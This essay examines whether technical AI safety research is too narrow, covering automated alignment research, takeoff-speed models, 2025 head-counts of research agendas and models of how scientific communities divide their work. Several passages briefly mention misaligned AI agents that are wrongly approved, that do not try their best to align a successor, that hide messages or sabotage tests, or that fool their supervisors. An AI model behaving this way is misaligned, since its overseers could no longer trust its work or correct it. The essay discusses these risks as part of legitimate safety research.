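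This is the plan's weakest point. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether an honesty test on today's model is any evidence of a much more capable model's honesty. An agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later research corrects such errors in most fields, but in alignment a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

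Small risks also add up over a long chain of handovers. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned agent, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through ten generations without a wrongful approval is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Agents that share training data and methods will probably not make independent errors, since a later agent may have the same blind spot that caused an earlier mistake.

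The plan therefore depends on the first agents being trustworthy and on people being able to judge their research. Shah and colleagues point out that security measures may stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but can't make it try its best to align its successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) goes further and calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the last automated researcher would itself be alignment work that people had to get right. This is a good objection to leaving people out altogether, but a much weaker one to using AI as an assistant, which the essay supports.

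Pluralists can also use the plan to argue for their own side. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to take over experimental work first, because that work needs much the same skills as ordinary AI research, which companies are automating anyway. Conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. He concludes that work that complements the coming experiments, such as deciding what they should measure, now deserves higher priority. If he is right, people who believe in automation have a reason to move some human researchers from experiments to conceptual work. But much of that work would still be about current models, so his argument gives less support to people who study very different designs.

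Companies are already handing AI research over to AI systems while this disagreement continues. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, although people still set the overall direction. They say the leading companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028, and quote a company leader's admission that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

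### The dependence on gradual progress

A commenter on Kidd's post, whom others addressed as James, claimed that all the prominent approaches to alignment "lean very hard on slow takeoff", meaning that they need AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to notice problems and fix them. He thought people assumed a slow takeoff because it made alignment so much easier, and had mostly given up trying to find out whether the assumption was true.

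James was also sceptical of the pluralists' remedy. Even if theorists prepared for a sudden takeoff, he expected companies to keep using the easier methods. The theory would matter only if it persuaded them to stop, or produced a method that also worked better when progress was slow, and he thought both were unlikely. This is a serious problem for the argument that theoretical research is insurance, because the theory can't protect anyone unless somebody uses it.

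DeepMind's version of the assumption is more careful. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities rise gradually as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume that this happens slowly in calendar time. A simple growth model, which they take from economics, shows the difference. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

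The left side is the growth rate of A. On the right, θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips c, then I = cA, and the growth rate becomes θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about sixteen days. The software still passes through every level of efficiency, but researchers who need three months to test each new system can't keep up after the fifth doubling.

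Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β for AI research. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio λ/β from other kinds of software. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83, which would mean slowing growth. The middle estimates for four other areas were above 1, but they were too uncertain to be conclusive. The model also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, which could slow growth a lot.

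If progress does speed up like this, DeepMind proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well. The argument for studying current methods therefore depends on the plan to automate alignment. If AI agents can't do reliable safety research, gradual progress may still leave people too little time to respond.

James's complaint that people had given up on the question is less true than it was in 2024. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the company's internal AI systems probably contributed. Researchers can use such measurements to see that progress is speeding up, but not to rule out a sudden jump later.

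### Where the sides really differ

Ammann wants more experiments, and DeepMind's researchers accept that foundational work could be valuable. That leaves three main points of disagreement:

- They disagree about how narrow the field is, partly because some people count agendas and others count framings. If plenty of people already study other framings, the case for moving more researchers there is weaker.
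- They disagree about when variety pays. Another researcher might add more to a large team with good tools, or to a problem that almost nobody is studying. The answer depends on how many people an agenda needs, how much time is left and whether the existing agendas would fail together.
- They disagree about whether safety methods carry over to new systems. If a method keeps working when developers change a model's design or training, today's research will be useful even if future AI is fairly different. If small changes often break it, the defenders could be right that the current paradigm will last and still be unprepared for the systems it produces.

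## How narrow the field is when measured

The disagreement about how narrow the field is should be the easiest of the three to settle, because it mostly requires counting people. But the two counts from 2025 differ by a factor of about four, and the more detailed count gives very different answers depending on how one groups the people in it.

### Two head-counts

The detailed count comes from Arb Research, whose catalogue covers the year to 30 November 2025 and divides technical safety work into about 70 agendas. The compilers group work into an agenda by similar methods or aims, or by what the project's *Methodology* calls "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". For 64 agendas they also estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on each, usually as a wide range, such as 10–50 for unlearning. They explain how they found the papers but not how they estimated the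 head-counts, so the ranges are best read as informed guesses.

The table adds up these guesses under headings similar to the catalogue's. Where the compilers wrote "over 500" or "100+", the table uses the lowest possible number.

| Kind of work | Agendas with an estimate | FTE range | Midpoint (rounded) | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 1 | over 500 | 500 | 43 |
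| Other work on the training and behaviour of current models | 16 | 311–915 | 610 | 179 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384–934 | 660 | 202 |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 12 | 361–690 | 530 | 183 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 4 | 20–80 | 50 | 25 |
| Other AI designs | 3 | 12–115 | 60 | 13 |
| Mathematical theory | 8 | 14–73 | 40 | 65 |
| Groups of AI systems, and AI in society | 6 | 40–65 | 50 | 62 |
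| Total | 64 | 1,642–3,372 | 2,500 | 772 |

*Evals* (2025), a page in the online catalogue Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 183 papers on evaluations. Nearly a third of them (57) are in the entry for attacking current models to see what they do.

Several agendas that critics care about have very few researchers. The compilers estimate that 1–10 people, including John Wentworth, work on natural abstractions, the study of how different minds come to use the same concepts. They estimate 3 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, 1–5 for Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI and 1–10 for Bengio's Scientist AI. Their estimate for AI with formal safety guarantees is 10–100, which is too wide to be very informative. The entry for agent foundations lists eight researchers and ten papers or posts but gives no estimate.

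The other 2025 count started with organisations instead of papers. Its author found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) each had. The 68 active technical organisations had about 620 FTE in total, and 45 organisations working on policy, advocacy and similar matters had 489. The round figures of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers come from these totals.

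Arb Research's catalogue leaves out most policy work, so only the technical figures are comparable. Its figure of 2,500 is about four times the organisation count's 620. Part of the gap comes from the AI companies. The organisation count includes 90 technical safety staff at four of them (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta). Arb Research puts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, because it includes the post-training teams at most of the companies. These teams take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to behave as an assistant. Some of that work makes the model safer and some just makes it more useful, which is presumably why the compilers say the figure is over 500 "in some sense".

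Without iterative alignment, Arb Research's midpoints still add up to about 2,000, but that total probably counts some people more than once. The catalogue can list one person under several agendas, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" name the same ten people and give the same estimate of 30–60. If those are the same 30–60 people, the total counts them twice.

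The organisation count, by contrast, misses academics whose groups do not call themselves AI safety groups. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, though a researcher there replied that it had about 18 technical staff. Probably between 620 and 2,500 separate people did technical safety work in 2025.

Both totals are also about a year old. Arb Research's compilers thought the field was growing by about 20% a year, so it was presumably larger by late 2026. But narrowness depends on each agenda's share of the field, and those shares would stay the same if every agenda grew at the same rate.

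### The effective number of agendas

Sixty-four agendas sounds like a lot of variety, but nearly everyone could be working on one of them. The effective number of agendas takes this into account. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the shares of people working on each agenda, the effective number is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen people work on the same agenda (if the same person can be picked twice). With 64 agendas of equal size, the chance is 1 in 64, so N is 64. If one agenda has half the people and ten others have 5% each, the sum is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275, so N is about 3.6, even though there are eleven agendas.

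Arb Research's midpoints give an effective number of 17 agendas. Iterative alignment has only about 20% of the people but contributes about two-thirds of the sum of squared shares, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares. Without this agenda, the effective number rises to 33.5.

Both figures are defensible. Post-training staff decide a lot about how real models behave, so a count of safety work that omits them leaves out some of the most influential people. But most of them would still have their jobs if nobody worried about AI safety, because companies need assistants that follow instructions. A critic who wants to know where people go when they choose a career in safety research should probably use the higher figure.

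These answers vary widely with the values chosen from each range. With iterative alignment fixed at 500, the answer runs from 8.7, where the field looks narrowest, to 24, where it looks widest. Without iterative alignment, it runs from about 17 to about 43. Because "over 500" has no upper limit, the true figure for iterative alignment could be 1,000, which would lower the midpoint answer from 17 to 8.

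A bigger problem is that the effective number depends on how the compilers divided the work into agendas. Arb Research splits iterative alignment into six smaller entries, such as changing a model during its main training or steering it while it runs, but gives only one headcount for all of them. If the 500 people were spread evenly across the six entries and each entry counted as an agenda, the effective number would rise from 17 to 39 without anyone changing what they do. A critic could just as easily merge the 14 interpretability agendas and lower the number. So a count of agendas can't settle the argument until the two sides agree on what makes two agendas different.

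### What the agendas study

The critics' complaint about unfamiliar designs suggests a simpler way to divide the catalogue, by the kind of system each agenda studies. Most agendas study trained models like today's. These include iterative alignment, monitoring, interpretability, evaluations and the use of AI to supervise AI. The other three groups cover other AI designs, mathematical theory, and groups of AI systems and their place in society.

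Using the midpoint of each range, 94% of the people study current models, and the other three groups have between 1.7% and 2.5% each. The effective number of groups, which would be 4 if people were spread evenly, is 1.1, or 1.2 if iterative alignment is excluded.

This result hardly depends on the guesses. Even with every estimate for current models at its lowest and every other estimate at its highest, the effective number is only 1.3, or 1.5 without iterative alignment. Some of the sorting is debatable, since research on reinforcement-learning agents, for example, is partly about systems quite unlike chatbots. Moving that research, work on limiting how hard a system optimises, and work on human-like learning into one separate group raises the effective number only to 1.2. Other changes would lower it, since some of the research on groups of AI systems consists of experiments on language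 models.

The agendas outside the main group are also small individually. Of the 17 with estimates, 13 have a midpoint below ten people, compared with only four of the 47 agendas on current models. Defenders of concentration can argue from this that variety has already spread people too thinly, because if an agenda needs ten people to make progress, as in the earlier example, most of the alternatives have too few. But critics can use the same figures to argue that moving a few people would make a large difference. Fifty more researchers would double the group working on theory but add only about 2% to the group working on current models.

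The field looks more varied when agendas are grouped by how difficult they assume alignment to be. Arb Research's compilers guessed this for most agendas, using three levels. At the easiest level, which the entries call "average", a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, and a model can't deceive people well without practice. At the hardest, models commonly seek power, hide messages in ordinary text and deceive people at the first attempt. Of the people in agendas with a clear label, about 60% work on the easiest level and about 20% on each of the other two. The effective number is 2.3 out of a possible 3. Without iterative alignment it rises to 2.7, close to an even split.

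| How the people are divided | Effective number with iterative alignment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| By agenda (64 agendas) | 17 | 33.5 |
| By the kind of system studied (4 groups) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| By assumed difficulty (3 levels) | 2.3 | 2.7 |

A research framing includes assumptions about both which system to study and how difficult safety will be. Someone who expects a model to sabotage its tests and someone who expects it to be basically honest may disagree about almost everything except which system to study. If two agendas must match on both assumptions to share a framing, the effective number of framings is about 2.4. That supports the claim that many agendas rest on few framings, but it also shows why a researcher who studies deceptive models might object to the claim that everyone in the field thinks alike.

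The catalogue's website offers another way to test for streetlighting. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes thirteen difficulties from a well-known list and counts the agendas that would help with each one if they succeeded. The three most popular are these:

- goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations (29 agendas);
- a superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it (26);
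- human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be disastrous (24).

Together these account for 79 of the 128 links between agendas and problems, and the effective number of problems is 6.6 out of 13. No agenda addresses the problem that the plans needed to prevent a disaster might be too complicated for people to check, and only one addresses the problem that preventing a disaster might itself require dangerous AI.

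The most popular problem on the list is very close to Soares's sharp left turn, which Soares said most plans ignored. This fits poorly with a simple version of Wentworth's argument. Wentworth could reply that researchers can aim at a hard problem while working on an easy version of it, and the phrase "if they succeeded" allows for that. The counts show which problems researchers could claim to be working on, but not whether the work would solve any of them.

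### What the counts miss

Arb Research's compilers say they tried to include early or hard-to-judge work, but "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean things one can already write a paper about. If the most unusual ideas are still in private documents and conversations, the field is wider than it looks. But a great many people would have to be missing to change the result. Adding 200 unseen researchers, split equally among other designs, theory and groups of AI systems, would more than double those three categories, but the effective number by system would still be only 1.3.

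Private work at AI companies probably has the opposite effect. Transformer reports that safety research increasingly takes place in companies and in non-profits that have more resources and move faster than universities. Companies don't publish everything they do, and the catalogue reflects this. It lists 43 papers and posts for the 500 or more people in iterative alignment, or one for every 12 people. For the eight theory agendas with head-counts, it lists 55, or more than one per person. Judging the field by its publications would therefore overestimate how much effort goes into theory. Work on current models accounts for 82% of the papers and posts but 94% of the people.

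The compilers' search for papers was also biased toward work already recognized as AI safety. According to *Methodology*, they looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", for everything written by about 120 AI safety researchers, and for all the posts on the Alignment Forum. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. This made it easy to find a theorist who posts on the forum or anyone on the list of 120, but not an engineer who proves that a robot's controller can't exceed a speed limit and calls the work control theory. Ten friends in AI safety then reviewed the draft, and the compilers asked another fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best. These checks should have caught many errors about known agendas, but they were less likely to turn up agendas that nobody in that circle had heard of.

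The claim about values and society is the hardest to test with these numbers, because the catalogue's definition of technical safety excludes most of the relevant work. It leaves out misuse, policy, AI rights and "resilience and indirect risk". The catalogue does include an agenda on whose values AI should follow, with 5–15 people, including Seth Lazar. But research on how landlords use tenant-screening software would mostly fall outside its scope, so the low count partly reflects the definition. Co-authorship data help somewhat, though they measure who works together rather than what people assume.

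The organisation count suggests that safety work as a whole is broader than its technical part, since the non-technical organisations counted employ nearly 500 people. But the count provides little information about technical framings, because its largest technical category is "miscellaneous".

### Whether the field is getting narrower

These figures describe only 2025. Arb Research's catalogue can't show whether the field is converging over time, because its compilers redraw their list of agendas every year. In 2024 they divided the field into work on controlling models and work on understanding them. In 2025 they divided it by whether researchers look inside a model or only at what it does, and added a section for groups of AI systems. The number of links also grew, from about 200 in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which the compilers attribute partly to having "looked harder".

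The organisation count gives a little evidence of convergence. It lists four groups, with 18 people in total, that worked on agent foundations in 2023. MIRI, which had 10 of those people, stopped its technical research in 2024 and is now listed among the advocacy groups. That leaves 8 people at three organisations, while the technical field as a whole was growing by about 21% a year. But these numbers are very small, and the count has only one staff estimate for each organisation, not one for each year. The whole fall also comes from MIRI. The other three groups were still active in 2025, so the count gives no sign that other researchers gave up on theory when MIRI did.

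Non-technical work, by contrast, has grown from a quarter of the total in 2022 to nearly half in 2025, by the same author's estimates. The 2022 figures were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Some of that growth may come from more complete lists, but the British and American government institutes and the European AI Office did not exist in 2022.

AI tools could make technical research narrower in future. If many researchers ask the same few models what to work on next, they may get the same few suggestions. Arb Research lists two relevant papers: *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, about how alike language models are in open-ended tasks, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues. Similar models would narrow research only if researchers followed their suggestions without adding much of their own, and experiments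 on models alone can't show whether researchers do that.

Tools can also distort the literature a researcher sees. Arb Research's compilers used language models to filter and sort more than 3,000 links, found that the models systematically left things out, and went through the links again by hand. They also asked a model to reorganise their list of agendas, but the results "weren't very good". Some errors still got into the catalogue's entry on "neglected approaches", a search for good ideas that others have overlooked. Someone from AE Studio, which does this work, reported that all three paper titles in the first version were invented, although the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The invented titles were plausible blends of the company's themes. This is one mistake with 2025 tools, and the entry now has the right titles, but it shows how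 a summary can replace unusual work with something more familiar.

Automated researchers could change how much work each agenda gets even if no person switched agendas. In 2026, Anthropic's agents did well on ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks. If agents like these did as much iterative alignment work as 1,000 extra people, the effective number of agendas would fall from 17 to about 5, even if every other agenda kept the same number of people.

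In that case the lower number would not mean that anyone had abandoned a problem. The problems Soares worries about, which nobody works on, would be no more neglected than before. They would become more neglected if funders and researchers moved towards the areas where agents made quick progress. But agents could also take over the experiments while people moved to the conceptual work that Cotton-Barratt thinks deserves higher priority. To tell which was happening, someone would have to count people and agents separately each year, using the same list of agendas.

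## What models of scientific communities say about variety

Philosophers and economists have used simplified models of science to study whether a field would do better if some of its researchers switched approaches. Head-counts show only where researchers work now. A modeller imagines a group of researchers who choose between rival approaches, then calculates or simulates how often the group reaches the right answer. The models weren't designed for AI safety, and some of their assumptions fit it badly.

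### When it pays to split a field

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, thinks a scientific community can be better off when a few members persist with an unpopular theory, even if they are being unreasonable. By the 1790s nearly all chemists had given up on phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, but Joseph Priestley and a few others kept working on it. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Only continental drift turned out to be right, but Kitcher thinks both communities benefited from their stubborn minority.

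His model shows when a group should want such a minority. Suppose an approach is right with probability p, and n researchers who work on a right approach find the answer with probability 1 − e^(−rn). The approach then succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−rn))

The number r measures how much one researcher contributes. Each additional researcher cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction, so the tenth raises the chance of success by less than the first.

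Now suppose approach A is right with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3. They can't both be right, and there is a 10% chance that neither is. A field of ten researchers has these chances of finding the answer:

| Researchers on A and B | r = 0.5 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.6% | 23.6% |
| 9 and 1 | 71.1% | 23.2% |
| 6 and 4 | 83.0% | 21.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 82.6% | 19.9% |

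When r is 0.5, the tenth person on A adds about a quarter of a percentage point, because nine people would almost certainly have found the answer if A were right. That person would add 11.8 points as the first researcher on B. When r is 0.05, nine people would probably have missed the answer even if A were right. The tenth then adds 1.9 points on A and would add 1.5 on B, so everyone should stay on A.

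Splitting therefore helps when extra people on the favoured approach soon add little. Kitcher's condition for splitting a field of N researchers is r × N > ln(p_A / p_B), where the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69, in this example. His formula allows fractions of a researcher. With whole people, the field should send someone to B once it has three members if r is 0.5, or fifteen if r is 0.05.

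A field that doesn't know r can still compare the possible mistakes. Putting everyone on A when r is 0.5 lowers the chance of success by 23 percentage points compared with a 6–4 split, while choosing the split when r is 0.05 lowers it by less than 3. If the two values of r are equally likely, the split succeeds 52% of the time and putting everyone on A succeeds 42% of the time. The split's advantage depends on B having a serious chance of being right. If that chance were only 3%, an 8–2 split would gain about 1 point over putting everyone on A when r is 0.5 and lose more than 3 when r is 0.05.

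The approaches can also differ in how quickly they respond to effort. Suppose A has an r of 0.5 and B, which is still right with probability 0.3, has an r of 0.05. B is now the sort of problem on which John Wentworth's Alice got stuck. The best division is still six people on A and four on B, which succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% with everyone on A. Slow progress on B is therefore a poor reason to abandon it when A already has plenty of people. But the four researchers on B would have only about a 5% chance of solving the problem, and a funder who judged them by results would probably stop paying them.

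### Teams that need a minimum size

The argument for concentration in AI safety often assumes that a tiny team achieves almost nothing. Kitcher has a second version of his model for this case. Let m be the number of people an approach needs to reach its full potential, and let x = n/m be the fraction it has. Its chance of success is

p × (3x² − 2x³)

until x reaches 1, after which more people don't help. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as the team grows, and then levels off.

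With the same ten researchers, if each approach needs four people, a 6–4 split gives both their full chance and succeeds 90% of the time, while concentrating on A succeeds 60% of the time. If each needs ten, concentrating still succeeds 60% of the time, but splitting succeeds only 49% of the time. If each needs twenty, the figures are 30% for concentrating and 16% for splitting. A critic of the field's narrowness therefore has to say how many people a neglected agenda needs and whether anyone could assemble that many. Most of the alternatives in the 2025 catalogue had fewer than ten people.

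### Why researchers may fail to divide the work

Even when a split would be best for the field, each researcher may have good reasons to choose A. Kitcher imagines a country whose chemists all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree on which of two methods is more promising, so all of them use it, and they fail because only the other method would have worked.

In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so a crowded method is less attractive. With r at 0.5, seven of our ten researchers settle on A and three on B. Each researcher on A has about an 8.3% chance of the prize, which would fall to 6.5% if they switched to B, and anyone on B would also lower their chance by switching. The group succeeds 81.5% of the time, close to the best possible 83.0%, although no member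 is trying to help the group.

This mechanism can break down when an approach needs several people. If each approach needs four, someone who leaves a group of ten on A to work alone on B lowers their chance of the prize from 6% to 4.7%. If two people leave together, each has a 7.5% chance. A third then gains by joining them, and the field ends up with seven people on A, three on B and an 85% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that a field may benefit from laboratory heads who can take their students with them when they change direction. In AI safety, too, it may be easier for a research group to start on a neglected problem than for one person to leave a big team.

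Scientists often spread themselves over different approaches to some extent without anyone planning it. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* mentions grants, prizes and prestige among the signals that lead them to do so. In Kitcher's model, though, they spread out because solving the problem brings a large reward, which they would share with fewer rivals on a less crowded approach. An AI safety researcher on a short grant mostly needs something to show before the next application, which favours approaches that reliably produce results.

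### When sharing results leads a group astray

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's chances of success from the beginning. In other models, they have to learn those chances, and a group can abandon the better approach because everyone has seen the same misleading result.

Research on stomach ulcers shows how this might happen. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused them. In 1954 an American specialist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings had come from contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. His study was large and careful enough to persuade almost everyone, so research on bacteria nearly stopped, and for about thirty years most specialists blamed acid. Barry Marshall, who helped overturn this view, drank a solution of the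 bacteria, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) studies a general version of the problem, using a model in which doctors choose between two drugs. The doctors know that drug A works half the time. Drug B works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently prefer to 1,000 patients, then revises their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. A doctor who prefers A can still learn about B from a colleague who uses it, but if everyone prefers A, nobody learns anything new about B.

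By chance, B will cure fewer than half of a batch of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If all the doctors see one another's results, a bad run early on can lead everybody to switch to A, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, only a few see the bad run, and others keep using B long enough to discover that it is better. In these simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

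The ring's advantage shrinks quickly as B improves, so this result doesn't show that scientists should generally talk less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings to test how far the result holds. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 patients makes B look worse than A only about 5% of the time, so there are few misleading results to spread.

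Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 doctors and B back at 50.1%, groups that shared everything chose the right drug 99.12% of the time, and the rings did so every time. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything. Few people would accept that delay to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

The ring helps when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that using it then means withholding information when good information is scarce. They suggest instead letting everyone see all the data but having some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more evidence before anyone abandons it. They also doubt that we know which real communities resemble the model closely enough for its result to apply.

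### Searching among many approaches

Researchers often have far more than two options, and one approach can lead them to another. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg describes a model of this situation that he developed with Ryan Muldoon. Each point on a landscape represents a research approach, and its height represents how much researchers would learn by using it. They don't know the landscape's shape at first and have to discover it by exploring.

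Suppose nine approaches in a row have values of 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1, 4, 8 and 9. Xenia is using the third, worth 6. Both approaches next to it are worse, so she has no reason to move. Yusuf is using the seventh, worth 4. If he copies Xenia because her approach looks better, they will both stay at 6. If he instead tries the next approach in the row, he will find the 8 and then the 9, and Xenia can join him.

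Copying the best available approach is sensible for Yusuf if he has to produce something this year, but it can hurt the group. Wu's simulations in *Better than Best* suggest that people can avoid this without ignoring one another. When members switched to a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own, they converged more slowly, and their groups sometimes did better than groups whose members always switched to the best one.

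Experiments with people give this some support. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes several laboratory studies in which limiting what participants could see of one another's work sometimes improved the group's performance on search problems, by encouraging more varied behaviour. Variety brings little benefit on easy problems, where any reasonable search would find the best option. Zollman also says that many of these models' larger predictions remain untested.

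A related claim, from a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, is that a group of people with different methods can beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers. A small example shows how this could happen. Ten possible solutions are numbered 0 to 9. Solution 2 is worth 4 points, solution 4 is worth 6, solution 7 is worth 7, solution 9 is worth 10, and the rest are worth nothing. Pat can check only the solution two places ahead, Quinn can check only the one three places ahead, and each moves if the new solution is better. Starting from 0, Pat gets stuck at solution 4 with 6 points, while Quinn checks solution 3 and stays at 0. If they work together, Quinn can move them from solution 4 to 7, and Pat can then move them to 9, which is worth 10 points.

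Pat is the better problem-solver, but a second Pat would add nothing. If Pat works with Quinn, Pat gets them to solution 4, Quinn finds solution 7 from there, and Pat then finds solution 9. Quinn is useless alone but raises the team's score from 6 to 10.

The example works because Quinn's method succeeds where Pat's fails. A third person who could look only one place ahead would be just as different from Pat but would contribute nothing. The model therefore gives AI safety a reason to recruit people whose methods might get others past a particular obstacle, but not to value unfamiliar methods for their own sake. Pat and Quinn also both need to recognise that solution 7 is better than solution 4, because otherwise their different abilities might only lead them to argue.

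### Ways to keep variety alive

Modellers have found many conditions under which a group keeps investigating several options for longer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the things known to improve teamwork on hard problems do so in this way. "Transient" is important here, because the group also has to stop exploring at some point and use what it has learned. Most of the ways to preserve variety have costs:

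| What preserves variety | What it can cost |
|---|---|
| Researchers share fewer results | Everyone learns more slowly, even from good data |
| Some researchers hold very strong opinions | If they also hear little from others, the group may never agree |
| Researchers mildly prefer evidence that supports their views | A stronger preference can split the group permanently |
| One group ignores another's work | The group that ignores evidence may stay wrong, and the other is treated unfairly |
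| Companies keep their results private | Outsiders may settle on a worse option |
| Funders pay some people to explore | Those people take on projects that will probably fail |

Company secrecy is the most relevant of these to AI safety. In the models, a small group that reads everyone else's results but doesn't publish its own tends to do better than the rest. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer testing poor options, and the secretive group learns from those tests. An AI company whose safety team doesn't publish its results could improve its own models in the same way, but a smaller developer might keep using a method that the company already knew to be unreliable.

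One advantage of paying people to explore is that everyone can still share results. In the simplest model, a gambler with several slot machines mostly plays the one that has paid best so far but occasionally tries another. A scientific field could do the same by having every researcher spend a little time on unpopular ideas, or by having a few researchers do it full time. Having a few full-time explorers is more practical when the work requires years of training or special equipment. In the 2025 head-count, about 6% of technical AI safety researchers worked on something other than current AI models, so the field was already doing a little of this. We can't judge from the slot-machine model whether 6% is enough, because the right amount depends on how promising the alternatives are and how long the field has to use what it learns.

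Variety can also help people who want to delay or distort a conclusion. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. If scientists use a range of methods, a company can create doubt without bribing anyone, by funding those whose methods tend to give convenient answers. Similarly, the chief executive in Wentworth's story picks the theory that lets him keep racing, and such a theory would be easier to find if he had more to choose from.

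### What happened when leading scientists died

Simulations can't show whether established scientists keep other approaches out of a real field. For evidence, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died.

They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly.

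Azoulay and colleagues identified each scientist's subfields by taking papers the scientist had published in the last five years of their life and using an algorithm to find others on similar topics. The algorithm compared subject keywords, titles and abstracts, not citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with the scientist or cited them. Azoulay and colleagues then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. If, say, papers by outsiders rose by 12% in the first group and 3% in the second over the same years, their estimate of the death's effect would be the difference, 9 percentage points.

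After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that papers by non-collaborators increased by 8.6% on average. These new papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The people who took over tended to be researchers from other fields rather than the dead scientist's rivals.

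The scientists apparently hadn't been using their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, since most of the new arrivals came to subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Friends of the dead scientist could still make entry harder, and fewer outsiders came where the remaining researchers formed a close group or shared a narrow set of ideas, or where former collaborators could influence funding and publication.

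This is good evidence that a field can neglect worthwhile approaches without anyone deliberately suppressing them. It doesn't show that these subfields had too little variety overall, because highly cited papers aren't necessarily right, and the outsiders might have done equally good work in the fields they left. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields, whereas AI safety researchers in many areas depend on the same few companies and funders.

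The closest case in AI safety is MIRI's decision to stop its technical research in 2024. The organisation count discussed earlier shows no sign that outsiders rushed into agent foundations afterwards, although it would have missed people who work alone. The comparison is also imperfect because MIRI had publicly lost hope in its approach, whereas a biologist's death removes a rival without suggesting that the biologist's subject was a dead end.

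### How far the assumptions fit AI safety

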